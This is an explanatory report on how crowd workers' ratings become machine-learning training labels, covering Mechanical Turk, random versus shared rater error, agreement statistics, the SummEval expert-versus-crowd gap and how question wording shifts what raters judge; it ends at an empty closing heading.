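# Crowd workers' ratings as training labels: question wording, label validity and aggregation when raters are not experts

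## How crowd ratings become training labels

Many machine learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. A spam filter learns from messages that somebody sorted into spam and not spam, and a chatbot learns which answers to prefer partly from people who picked the ones they liked. Crowd labelling means buying these judgements online, in small pieces, from many workers who usually have no training in the subject. Human annotation is also routine in research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 3,000 papers on language processing and found human annotation in 1,085 of them.

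### From a construct to a trained model

A patient on the telemedicine site HealthTap asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answered that the surgery might help but that nobody could guarantee it. A physician on the site said no, because the surgery is an elective procedure for something else. The physician explained that the condition usually follows a collapsed lung and is treated with a drain that lets the air out. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes both answers.

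Now suppose a company wants its own chatbot to give accurate medical answers, and has 10,000 question-and-answer pairs like the one from GPT-3. Each pair is an item to be judged, and medical accuracy is the construct, the property the company wants to measure. The construct is the company's own idea, and the people who judge the items (the raters) see only a labelling prompt, which contains a question, a set of answer options and perhaps some definitions and examples. The company might write "Is this a good answer to the patient's question?" and offer yes and no.

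The company posts the task online and asks for five raters per item. A rater with no medical training reads the emphysema item, where the answer is a calm, modest sentence that addresses the question. The screen shows nothing about collapsed lungs. "Good" could mean correct, but it could equally mean clear, polite or complete, which the rater can check without knowing any medicine. Suppose four of the five raters click yes.

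The company then aggregates the five clicks into one label, the value used in training. A majority vote gives "good", while an average gives 0.8, which partly reflects the dissenting rating. Either way, the training program receives 10,000 items, each with one label, and adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. It doesn't receive the wording of the prompt or any record of what the company meant to measure, so if raters judged politeness when the labels were meant to measure accuracy, the model learns politeness.

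*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic turned crowd workers' choices into training labels. Workers chatted with a model about anything they liked, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic threw out choices that workers marked as very weak preferences, treated the rest as equal, and trained a second model, called a preference model, to predict them. This model gives every reply a score. By the paper's formulas, a one-point gap between two replies means workers would pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. Anthropic then used these scores as the reward when training the assistant.

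The ratings in that project were meant to measure helpfulness and honesty, and the researchers left both largely to the workers' intuitions. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, even though these are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the team first identified its most prolific workers.

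For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, trained them on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Such instructions narrow the gap between the quality researchers want to measure and the question raters are asked. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, still lists as an open question whether professional crowd workers apply the preferences in their instructions or their own.

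### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the best-known place to buy ratings for most of the history of crowd labelling. Most of the Anthropic comparisons came from it.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters posted tasks and workers chose from a list. Each task was called a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, by AWS, the Amazon division that ran the marketplace, gives the example of identifying the colour of a car in a photo. A project to categorise 10,000 images became 10,000 HITs, and hundreds of workers could work on them at the same time. The requester chose how many different workers would answer each HIT and received all of their answers. Amazon suggested using several workers per HIT to check quality and to collect a range of views on subjective questions.

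Requesters paid workers per task, often a few cents. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, requesters had 30 days to approve or reject each piece of work, and could reject wrong answers. Amazon took no part in the decision. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour, after counting unpaid time such as searching for tasks and doing work that requesters then rejected. Only 4% of workers made more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. At those rates, raters have little reason to spend time looking up an unfamiliar term such as "subcutaneous emphysema".

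Requesters could restrict who took a task by setting qualifications. AWS's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the common ones: the number of HITs a worker had completed successfully, the share of past work that requesters had approved (the page uses 95% as its example), the worker's location, and a "Masters" status that Amazon awarded to workers with a long record of good performance. None of these qualifications measures domain expertise, the knowledge that a rater needs to judge the construct and that the labelling prompt does not supply. The approval rate reflected whether earlier requesters had accepted the worker's answers, on any kind of task. For anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 assignments, it did not reflect even that, because Amazon set the rate at 100%.

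A requester could measure workers' accuracy more directly with their own test. AWS's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* describes how to post some HITs whose answers are already known, score the workers on them, and admit only those who get at least 80% right. These known answers are gold labels, which the builder treats as correct when checking other labels. The requester can personally write gold labels for the colour of a car, but needs physicians to label at least a sample of medical answers.

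AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk best practices* warns requesters that very few workers "have the expertise you do" and tells them to design each task so that a relative or a friend could complete it. This advice works well when the obstacle is jargon or a confusing form. It does not help with the emphysema item, because a relative could give a wrong answer in ten seconds without finding the task confusing.

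Amazon closed the marketplace to new customers on July 30, 2026, and its *Closure FAQs* (2026) give September 30, 2026 as the date of permanent closure. Amazon gave no specific reason, saying in its notice only that the decision followed "an assessment". Press accounts cited competition from newer platforms and workers' use of chatbots to complete tasks as possible reasons.

The work has moved to newer firms. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among them, and says many of these firms focus on training and evaluating AI models. AI labs now tend to use vendors that employ vetted experts, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Pay is far higher than a few cents a task. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or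 more than $130 each on average, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the top of the range.

Builders can now hire experts to rate answers, but experts are expensive. Five ratings on each of 10,000 medical answers, at a minute per rating, take about 833 hours. That costs around $1,700 at the median wage Hara and colleagues found for crowd workers, and around $333,000 at an expert rate of $400 an hour. Few builders will pay the expert rate for every item, so it still matters what non-experts get right.

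### Random error and shared error

Random errors differ from rater to rater. One person misreads a sentence, another clicks the wrong button, and a third is tired by the fortieth item. Combining the ratings tends to cancel these errors out. Shared errors come from something in the item or the prompt that affects nearly everyone, such as a false claim in confident, readable prose. Many raters then make the same mistake on the same item, and combining their ratings preserves it.

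Suppose five raters each judge the same five medical answers, of which physicians consider three good and two bad. In both versions of the table below, every rater judges four of the five correctly. In the first version, each rater misjudges a different answer. In the second, all five are misled by answer 5, which is well written but wrong.

| Answer | Gold label | Votes with random error | Majority | Votes with shared error | Majority |
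|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 4 good, 1 bad | good | 5 good | good |
| 2 | good | 4 good, 1 bad | good | 5 good | good |
| 3 | good | 4 good, 1 bad | good | 5 good | good |
| 4 | bad | 1 good, 4 bad | bad | 5 bad | bad |
| 5 | bad | 1 good, 4 bad | bad | 5 good | good (wrong) |

In both versions, each of the five raters is 80% accurate. The majority vote produces a perfect set of labels when their errors are random, but one that is only 80% accurate when they all make the same errors. A builder who saw only the votes would probably trust the second set more, because its raters never disagree.

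Real random errors are not spread out so evenly. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of error on every item, the majority vote of five raters is wrong about 6% of the time, and that of 25 raters less than 0.1% of the time. Hiring more raters is therefore a cheap way to reduce random error. It does not help with answer 5, where all 25 raters would vote for the wrong label.

Most non-expert raters can make the same error, as ratings of medical answers show. Shekar and colleagues had four practising physicians grade 150 answers from GPT-3 for accuracy. Their combined grades put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group, where most of the grades were "maybe" or worse. In one experiment, 96 online participants each judged ten answers drawn from both groups and from doctors' answers, without knowing who had written them. They called the high-accuracy answers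 valid 95% of the time, the low-accuracy answers 87% of the time, and the doctors' answers 81% of the time.

The study trained no model on these ratings, but a simple calculation illustrates how they would perform as training labels. Suppose a builder collects five ratings per answer and takes the majority, and suppose every low-accuracy answer has the same 87% chance of a "valid" vote. The majority would then call about 98% of the low-accuracy answers valid, along with nearly 99.9% of the high-accuracy ones. The eight-point difference between the two groups in single ratings, already a weak signal, would shrink to less than two points. Real answers surely differ in how convincing they are, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But whenever raters are more likely than not to misjudge an item, adding more raters makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

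So many people likely err together in part because they respond to the same visible features. Participants in that experiment found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the answers were accurate. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found something similar with newer chatbots, though with only ten laypeople and five physicians. The ChatGPT answers that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for laypeople to follow.

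The pattern also appears with a 2026 model in *What Users Cannot See*, a study of emotional support by Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026). This matters because GPT-3 is old and its errors may have been unusually hard to spot. Lay raters judged whether a chatbot's reply endorsed the user's own version of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend had behaved badly. Their majority vote caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, so either the typical lay rater was barely better than chance at seeing the endorsement, or almost everyone missed it in some replies. Extra raters would help slowly in the first case and not at all in the second.

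Most of the choices a builder faces depend on whether random error or error shared across raters dominates. The builder can reduce random error by buying more ratings and combining them well, but correcting shared error takes a better question or somebody who knows the answer. The builder also needs gold labels to detect shared error, since it can't be seen from the ratings alone.

Gold labels can also contain errors that the experts share. Shekar and colleagues had three of their four physicians grade the doctors' answers as well, knowing which answers came from a doctor and which from GPT-3. These physicians graded the GPT-3 answers significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians graded the same answers without knowing the source, and their grades showed no significant difference between the two. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been better than their grades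 indicated, and the 87% figure may somewhat overstate how gullible the 96 participants were.

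## Agreement among raters is not validity

Agreement is the easiest quality to check in a set of ratings, because a builder can calculate it without any gold labels. It shows how much random error the ratings contain, but it can't reveal shared error. A simple formula makes the reason exact:

rating = construct + shared error + random error

Suppose raters score the accuracy of medical answers from 1 to 5. Shared error is the number of points by which raters in general overrate or underrate a particular answer, and random error is the rest of the error in one person's rating.

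Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings (their spread around the average) that comes from the construct and the shared error together. This part of the variance would recur if a new group of similar raters judged the same answers. Validity is how closely the ratings follow the construct alone. It can be expressed as a correlation, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, makes the same distinction, linking random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

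### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. Some of those matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the task. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a dialogue in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two people who label at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement is worse than chance. Ratings of medical answers could easily have the same problem if most of the answers are acceptable.

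Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests:

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 items, or 0.70. Person A uses "statement" 30% of the time and person B 40%, so by chance they would both choose "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This means the pair achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

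Kappa in this form suits two raters who both label everything. Crowd tasks rarely look like that, since different workers rate different items and often use a scale on which 4 and 5 are closer than 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha handles both complications. It compares disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For numerical scores it is usually the squared difference, so the distance between 1 and 5 is sixteen times the distance between 1 and 2. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers make a yes-or-no judgement on ten items and agree on six. Because 14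 of their 20 answers are the same value, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement, and alpha is only 0.095.

Kappa and alpha both correct for agreement by chance. Kappa estimates that chance from how often each rater uses each label, while alpha estimates it from the pooled ratings and also allows for missing ratings and near misses. Neither corrects for errors that raters share. As Artstein and Poesio put it, two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

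For numerical ratings, Artstein and Poesio show that alpha equals 1 minus the variance within items divided by the total variance. In the formula at the start of this section, ratings of the same item differ only because of random error. Alpha therefore estimates the reliability of a single rating, and differences between items count towards it whether they come from the construct or from error that raters share.

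### How averaging and shared error raise reliability

A builder who averages five ratings needs the reliability of the average, which is higher than that of one rating. Write C, S and E for the variances of the construct, the shared error and the random error, and assume that the three are unrelated. The reliability of one rating is:

R₁ = (C + S) / (C + S + E)

Averaging k ratings leaves C and S unchanged, because every rater contributes the same construct and the same shared error, but it divides E by k:

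Rₖ = (C + S) / (C + S + E/k)

Rewriting this in terms of R₁ gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which needs only the reliability of one rating and the number of raters:

Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

Combining ratings from several moderately reliable raters can produce a reliable score. If one rating has a reliability of 0.493, five combined have a reliability of 5 × 0.493 / (1 + 4 × 0.493) = 2.465 / 2.972, or 0.829.

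Shared error raises these figures. S is in both the numerator and the denominator of R₁, so increasing it moves R₁ towards 1. The correlation between the average rating and the construct is √(C / (C + S + E/k)), where S is only in the denominator, so increasing S lowers validity. The table shows this for five raters scoring medical answers. It assumes that accuracy, polish and random error each have a variance of 1, and that polished answers are no more accurate than others.

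| What the raters respond to | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average of five | Correlation of the average with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy and polish equally | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Polish | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |

Raters who respond to accuracy and polish equally are the most reliable of the three groups, but adding more of them would not raise the correlation with accuracy above 0.71. Raters who respond only to polish are as reliable as those who respond only to accuracy. Shared error can lower reliability only when it is negatively correlated with the construct. For example, if raters overrate the worst answers and underrate the best, the scores bunch together and reliability can fall.

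Reliability sets an upper limit on validity. The labels' correlation with the construct can't exceed √Rₖ, which is 0.91 for a reliability of 0.829, and it reaches that limit only if the raters share no error. Unreliable labels therefore can't be very valid, but reliable ones may have any validity from that limit down to zero. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made a similar point about test questions, which correspond to raters here: "High internal consistency may lower validity."

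### Two reliable panels with unrelated ratings

The ratings in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) best show the gap between agreement and validity. The study used 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 automatic systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five Mechanical Turk workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build into a whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency and relevance.

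The researchers required crowd workers to have at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate. The workers lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and earned an average of $12 an hour. The experts had each written about summarisation, two for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups received the same instructions.

Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts, so on agreement alone the crowd looked slightly better. The experts then rechecked scores that were more than two points from a colleague's, with their colleagues' scores visible, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise presumably came from correcting slips, and some may have come from deferring to each other, which would turn random error into shared error. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's scores and found that the correlation between the crowd's and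 the experts' averages was close to 0.

In one example, a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover, and a garbled summary said the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary an average of 2.0 for consistency, and the crowd gave it 3.4. For an accurate and well-written summary of the same story, the experts gave 5.0 and the crowd 3.8. Later researchers have tended to keep the experts' scores and drop the crowd's. *HaRiM+* (2022) does the same and attributes the practice to earlier work.

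Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, went back to the individual ratings and calculated the reliability of each panel's average. The 0.493 in the Spearman–Brown example is the crowd's single-rater reliability for coherence. The fourth column below gives the correlation that the same theory predicts if both panels measured the same thing and differed only through random error.

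| Quality | Reliability, 3 experts | Reliability, 5 crowd workers | Expected correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.040 |
| Consistency | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.072 |

Random error can't explain a gap of this size. At least one panel was consistently measuring something other than the quality in question.

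Narayanan then found that the system that wrote a summary explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowd's, which is what chance would give. Workers did score summaries of some articles higher than others, whichever system had written them. The source article explains 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's averages, compared with about 6% by chance. But this is only a small part of what the workers agreed on. Roughly two-thirds of the variance in their averages is consistent from worker to worker but explained by neither the article nor the system, and nobody has identified what it reflects.

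Narayanan tested several explanations for the gap between the panels:

- **Noise.** One worker's scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. On relevance, the workers agree with each other slightly more than the experts do.
- **Halo effect.** This is the habit of letting an overall impression colour every separate score, and Fabbri and colleagues had suspected it. The crowd's four scores do move together somewhat more than the experts' (an average correlation of 0.54, against 0.44). But if workers had simply rated overall quality four times, their overall scores should match the experts' overall scores, and that correlation is only 0.07.
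- **Length.** Crowd scores barely correlate with the length of the summary, at −0.01 to 0.09.

The cause remains unknown. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, since only the experts had a second round and saw each other's scores. Narayanan looked for other data to repeat the test on, but of the 13 collections examined, only SummEval supports the test at the level of single items. The paper doesn't claim that the experts were right, or that crowd workers do poor work in general.

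A clerical error could also produce this pattern. If sets of five crowd ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with each other, and the ratings would still differ between articles but not between systems. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published values of alpha, but that check could not detect such an error, because alpha does not depend on which summary each set of ratings is attached to.

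On balance, the experts' scores look more trustworthy than the crowd's. The manhole example supports them, and so do the scores Narayanan got from a language model for the same summaries. The model's scores correlate at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's, though the model may share some of the experts' biases. In any case, SummEval is meant for comparing summarisation systems, and these crowd ratings can't be used to tell the systems apart.

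### Testing the medical labels for validity

To find such a problem in the medical labels, a builder would have to check them against labels collected by a different method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Five workers who read the same prompt on the same screen are using very similar methods. A second panel of five adds little, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

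Convergent validity is agreement with a different measure of the same construct. To test for it, the builder could ask physicians to grade a few hundred of the 10,000 answers, or have a researcher check each claim in those answers against clinical guidelines, and then correlate the results with the crowd's labels. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople accepted low-accuracy answers almost as often as high-accuracy ones, which implies a correlation of only about 0.14 between one lay rating and the physicians' grouping.

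Agreement with another measure supports the validity of ratings only if that measure is itself sound. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses arrests as a measure of crime, so its scores would probably correlate with those of any other tool that does the same, and the correlation would hide the flaw. Similarly, laypeople's ratings could agree with a chatbot's because both favour fluent answers, which would not show that the ratings are valid.

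Discriminant validity requires that the labels not correlate strongly with things they were not meant to measure. To check this, the builder could have a separate group rate how readable each answer is. Accurate answers may be somewhat more readable, so a modest correlation is acceptable. But if the accuracy labels correlate at 0.7 with readability and at 0.2 with the physicians' grades, they measure readability more than accuracy. They may still be useful, since *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that a measure with poor validity for one purpose may work for another.

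Campbell and Fiske found failures of this kind throughout psychology. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings were highly reliable, at 0.74 to 0.89, but ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, and ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The tests were unreliable, which explains part of these low correlations, but the children also seem to have rated something like general likeability under all four trait names.

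An experiment can test whether ratings change when they should and stay the same when they should not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and gave them to seven AI judges tasked with spotting claims that went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed whether the claim was justified, according to human annotators. When the judges were set so that about 94% of their verdicts stayed the same after style edits, only 32% changed after edits that should have changed the verdict. A judge that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the style edits, so the builder needs both figures. With human raters, the builder could show one group an answer with the correct drug dose and another group the same answer with ten times the dose, then do the same with a polite and a blunt version. Average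 ratings should fall for the wrong dose but not for the blunt tone.

Criterion validity is the relation between the labels and an outside result that the builder cares about. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish concurrent validity, where the result is available at the same time, from predictive validity, where it comes later. If the crowd's labels are meant to replace physicians' grades, those grades serve as a concurrent criterion. To test predictive validity, the builder could follow up with some of the patients and see whether the doctors who examined them contradicted the answers.

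Cronbach and Meehl warned that the criterion used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. The grades from physicians who marked chatbot answers more harshly when they knew the source are a real example of a doubtful criterion. Conveniently available records can be even worse criteria. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Costs also reflect access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

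The builder can test content validity before buying any ratings, because it depends on the labelling prompt. The prompt should cover every part of the construct and nothing else. For medical accuracy, the parts might be whether the facts are true, whether they apply to this patient and whether the answer leaves out something dangerous. "Is this a good answer to the patient's question?" mentions none of these and lets raters judge clarity and politeness too. "Is the medical information in this answer correct?" is much closer, but it doesn't cover dangerous omissions, and a rater who has never heard of subcutaneous emphysema will not know how to rate an answer about it.

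## How the wording of the question changes what is judged

A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is accurate still has to click yes or no to get paid. The rater will most likely judge something easier, such as whether the answer sounds sensible, and report that as a judgement of accuracy. Even when raters can answer the question, small changes in its wording can lead them to judge something else.

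### Answering an easier question

A person asked about one property of a thing (the target attribute) may instead judge a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), normally without noticing the switch. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2018) called this attribute substitution in his 2002 Nobel lecture. For example, someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily examples of breakups come to mind.

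Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea with a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, wrote dull prose and liked science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers gave the third group reasons to distrust the sketch, so they should have relied mostly on the size of each field. The sketch fitted the smaller fields best, so a sensible ranking by likelihood would have been roughly the reverse of the ranking by resemblance. Instead, the two rankings correlated at 0.97.

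A builder can run the same test on medical labels by having one group rate the accuracy of the answers and another rate how confident they sound. If the two sets of averages are nearly identical, the "accuracy" ratings probably measure how confident the answers sound. Raters who see the same screen tend to substitute the same quality for the one they were asked to judge, so they share the error, and hiring more raters does not remove it.

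Raters of chatbot answers do seem to use confidence in this way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, hired crowd workers to mark factual errors in text from language models. Hidden instructions made some of the text assertive and some cautious. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The workers missed errors overall, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

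In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers replies that a model had written for a different request. The workers were told to judge facts without regard to the request, and being off topic doesn't make a reply less true, but they still marked more factual errors in these replies. They probably weren't being careless, because they rated the off-topic reply below the reply shown next to it more than 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that workers' first impressions of the whole reply affected how they judged its facts, which would be another halo effect.

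A rater may also understand the question but use it to express some other opinion. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker call this response substitution. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes an experiment in which people rated the quality of snack bars from a company that behaved either morally or immorally. Those who had no chance to comment used the quality question to express their view of the company's morals. Gal and Rucker suggest telling people in advance that they can add other opinions at the end.

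Respondents to political polls also sometimes use a question to express an opinion it didn't ask for, which is called response substitution. In a poll of 575 registered voters in Alabama, 29% said that allegations against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock (2021) argue that questions of this type exaggerate how much news changes people's minds, partly because of response substitution. In the medical task, a rater who finds an answer rude may mark it inaccurate if the form has nowhere else to record the rudeness.

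### Four questions about the same answer

Suppose the company's website bans false medical claims. A builder who wants labels for the site's answers could ask raters at least four different questions that are easy to mistake for the same one.

| Question | Wording for a medical answer | What a model trained on lay ratings would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature present? | "Does this answer contain a false medical claim?" | Which claims look false to the raters |
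| Is the rule broken? | "This site bans false medical claims. Does this answer break the rule?" | Which answers the raters are willing to penalise |
| Do you like it? | "Do you like this answer?" | Which answers please the raters, for any reason |
| Would others think so? | "Would most people say that this answer is accurate?" | What the raters believe about other people's opinions |

A rater could sincerely say that they see no false claim in GPT-3's reply about lung reduction surgery, that the reply breaks no rule, that they dislike it for being vague, and that most people would accept it. None of these four judgements includes the physician's objection that this is the wrong operation for the condition.

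A question like "Do you like it?" lets raters choose their own criteria. Preference ratings of chatbot answers often leave the criteria open in this way. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of workers score overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

"Would others think so?" asks raters to set aside their own taste and predict other people's judgments. This suits a builder who wants to forecast how the public will react, but people can be poor judges of what others think or feel. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own accounts of their emotions with labels from outside readers, and found that the readers often failed to recover what the writers had reported. Readers who were demographically similar to the writer did better. This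 evidence is only indirect, because guessing what a writer felt is a different task from guessing what the public would think of an answer. "Would a physician call this answer accurate?" at least refers to people qualified to judge, but a rater with no medical training would still be guessing.

Different wording doesn't guarantee different judgements. Shekar and colleagues had participants rate medical answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. GPT-3's low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' on all three, and participants were inclined to follow the advice in them. People who can't judge the medical content may be reporting the same overall impression in answer to every question.

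### Finding a feature and finding a violation

The first two questions in the table look almost the same, because if a site bans false claims, an answer that contains one breaks the rule. A builder could therefore ask raters only about features and apply the rule in code. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same labels as asking about the rule directly.

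The researchers invented four rules, each with three banned features. An item broke the rule if it had any one of them.

| Setting | Banned features | Average gap between the two kinds of label |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school dress code) | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirt | About 10 points |
| Meals (school policy) | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
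| Pets (dogs in a block of flats) | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance | About 20 points |
| Comments (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments. The 3,373 Mechanical Turk workers, from the United States and Canada, supplied 20 labels per item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any feature as present. In the normative condition, different workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment.

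The last column of the table gives the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, between the percentages of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" under the feature questions and under the direct question. Most of the gap came from the feature questions producing more violations. When gaps in opposite directions are allowed to cancel out, the average difference was less than 8 points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Twenty points is four workers out of 20, enough to turn a 12–8 majority for a violation into a 12–8 majority against one.

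The researchers also tested each item separately. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself, because a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance. The evidence for a difference in comments comes from the average over all 2,000 of them. The effect was much larger on contentious items, which the researchers defined as those where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. Among contentious meal items, 63% showed a significant difference.

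Part of the gap could arise because judging three features gives a worker three chances to raise a false alarm, while a single verdict gives only one. If a worker wrongly sees each absent feature 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm under an any-of-three rule is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But this can't easily explain why workers in the normative condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

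Balagopalan and colleagues checked three other explanations:

- **Missing context.** Workers who know that an outfit is for the office may see "high skin exposure" differently. A third group therefore answered the feature questions with some context, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome". Their labels still differed from the direct verdicts. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference to the feature labels, and for comments it raised the share of significantly different items from about 4% to 10%.
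- **Order.** Workers might have given a verdict first and then adjusted the features to fit it. On a subsample, the verdicts did not differ significantly when workers marked the features first.
- **Negative wording.** "Violation" might have made workers cautious. On a subsample, verdicts did not differ significantly when the question was about compliance with the rule.

The researchers' own suggestion is that workers gave close calls the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than misdescribing a photo. This can be written as a threshold. Let p be the rater's probability that the item breaks the rule, A the harm of a false accusation and M the harm of a missed violation. The rater should report a violation only when:

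p > A / (A + M)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for saying yes is 50% certainty. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to about 67%. A worker who is 60% sure that a meal is too sugary would then say yes to "Is the sugar content high?" and no to "Does this meal break the rule?"

This explanation fits the results, but the study did not measure how workers weighed the harms. The explanation also implies that the gap could reverse. If raters think leaving a dangerous medical answer online is worse than removing a good one, they should report more violations when asked the rule question than when asked the feature question.

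To see how much the gap matters for training, the researchers trained a standard image network and a standard text network on each kind of label, then tested them on new items with direct verdicts. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. On average, they lost as much accuracy as they would have if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted, or 50% to 95% of the data discarded. For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to direct verdicts improved its performance by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

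### Is the direct verdict the correct one?

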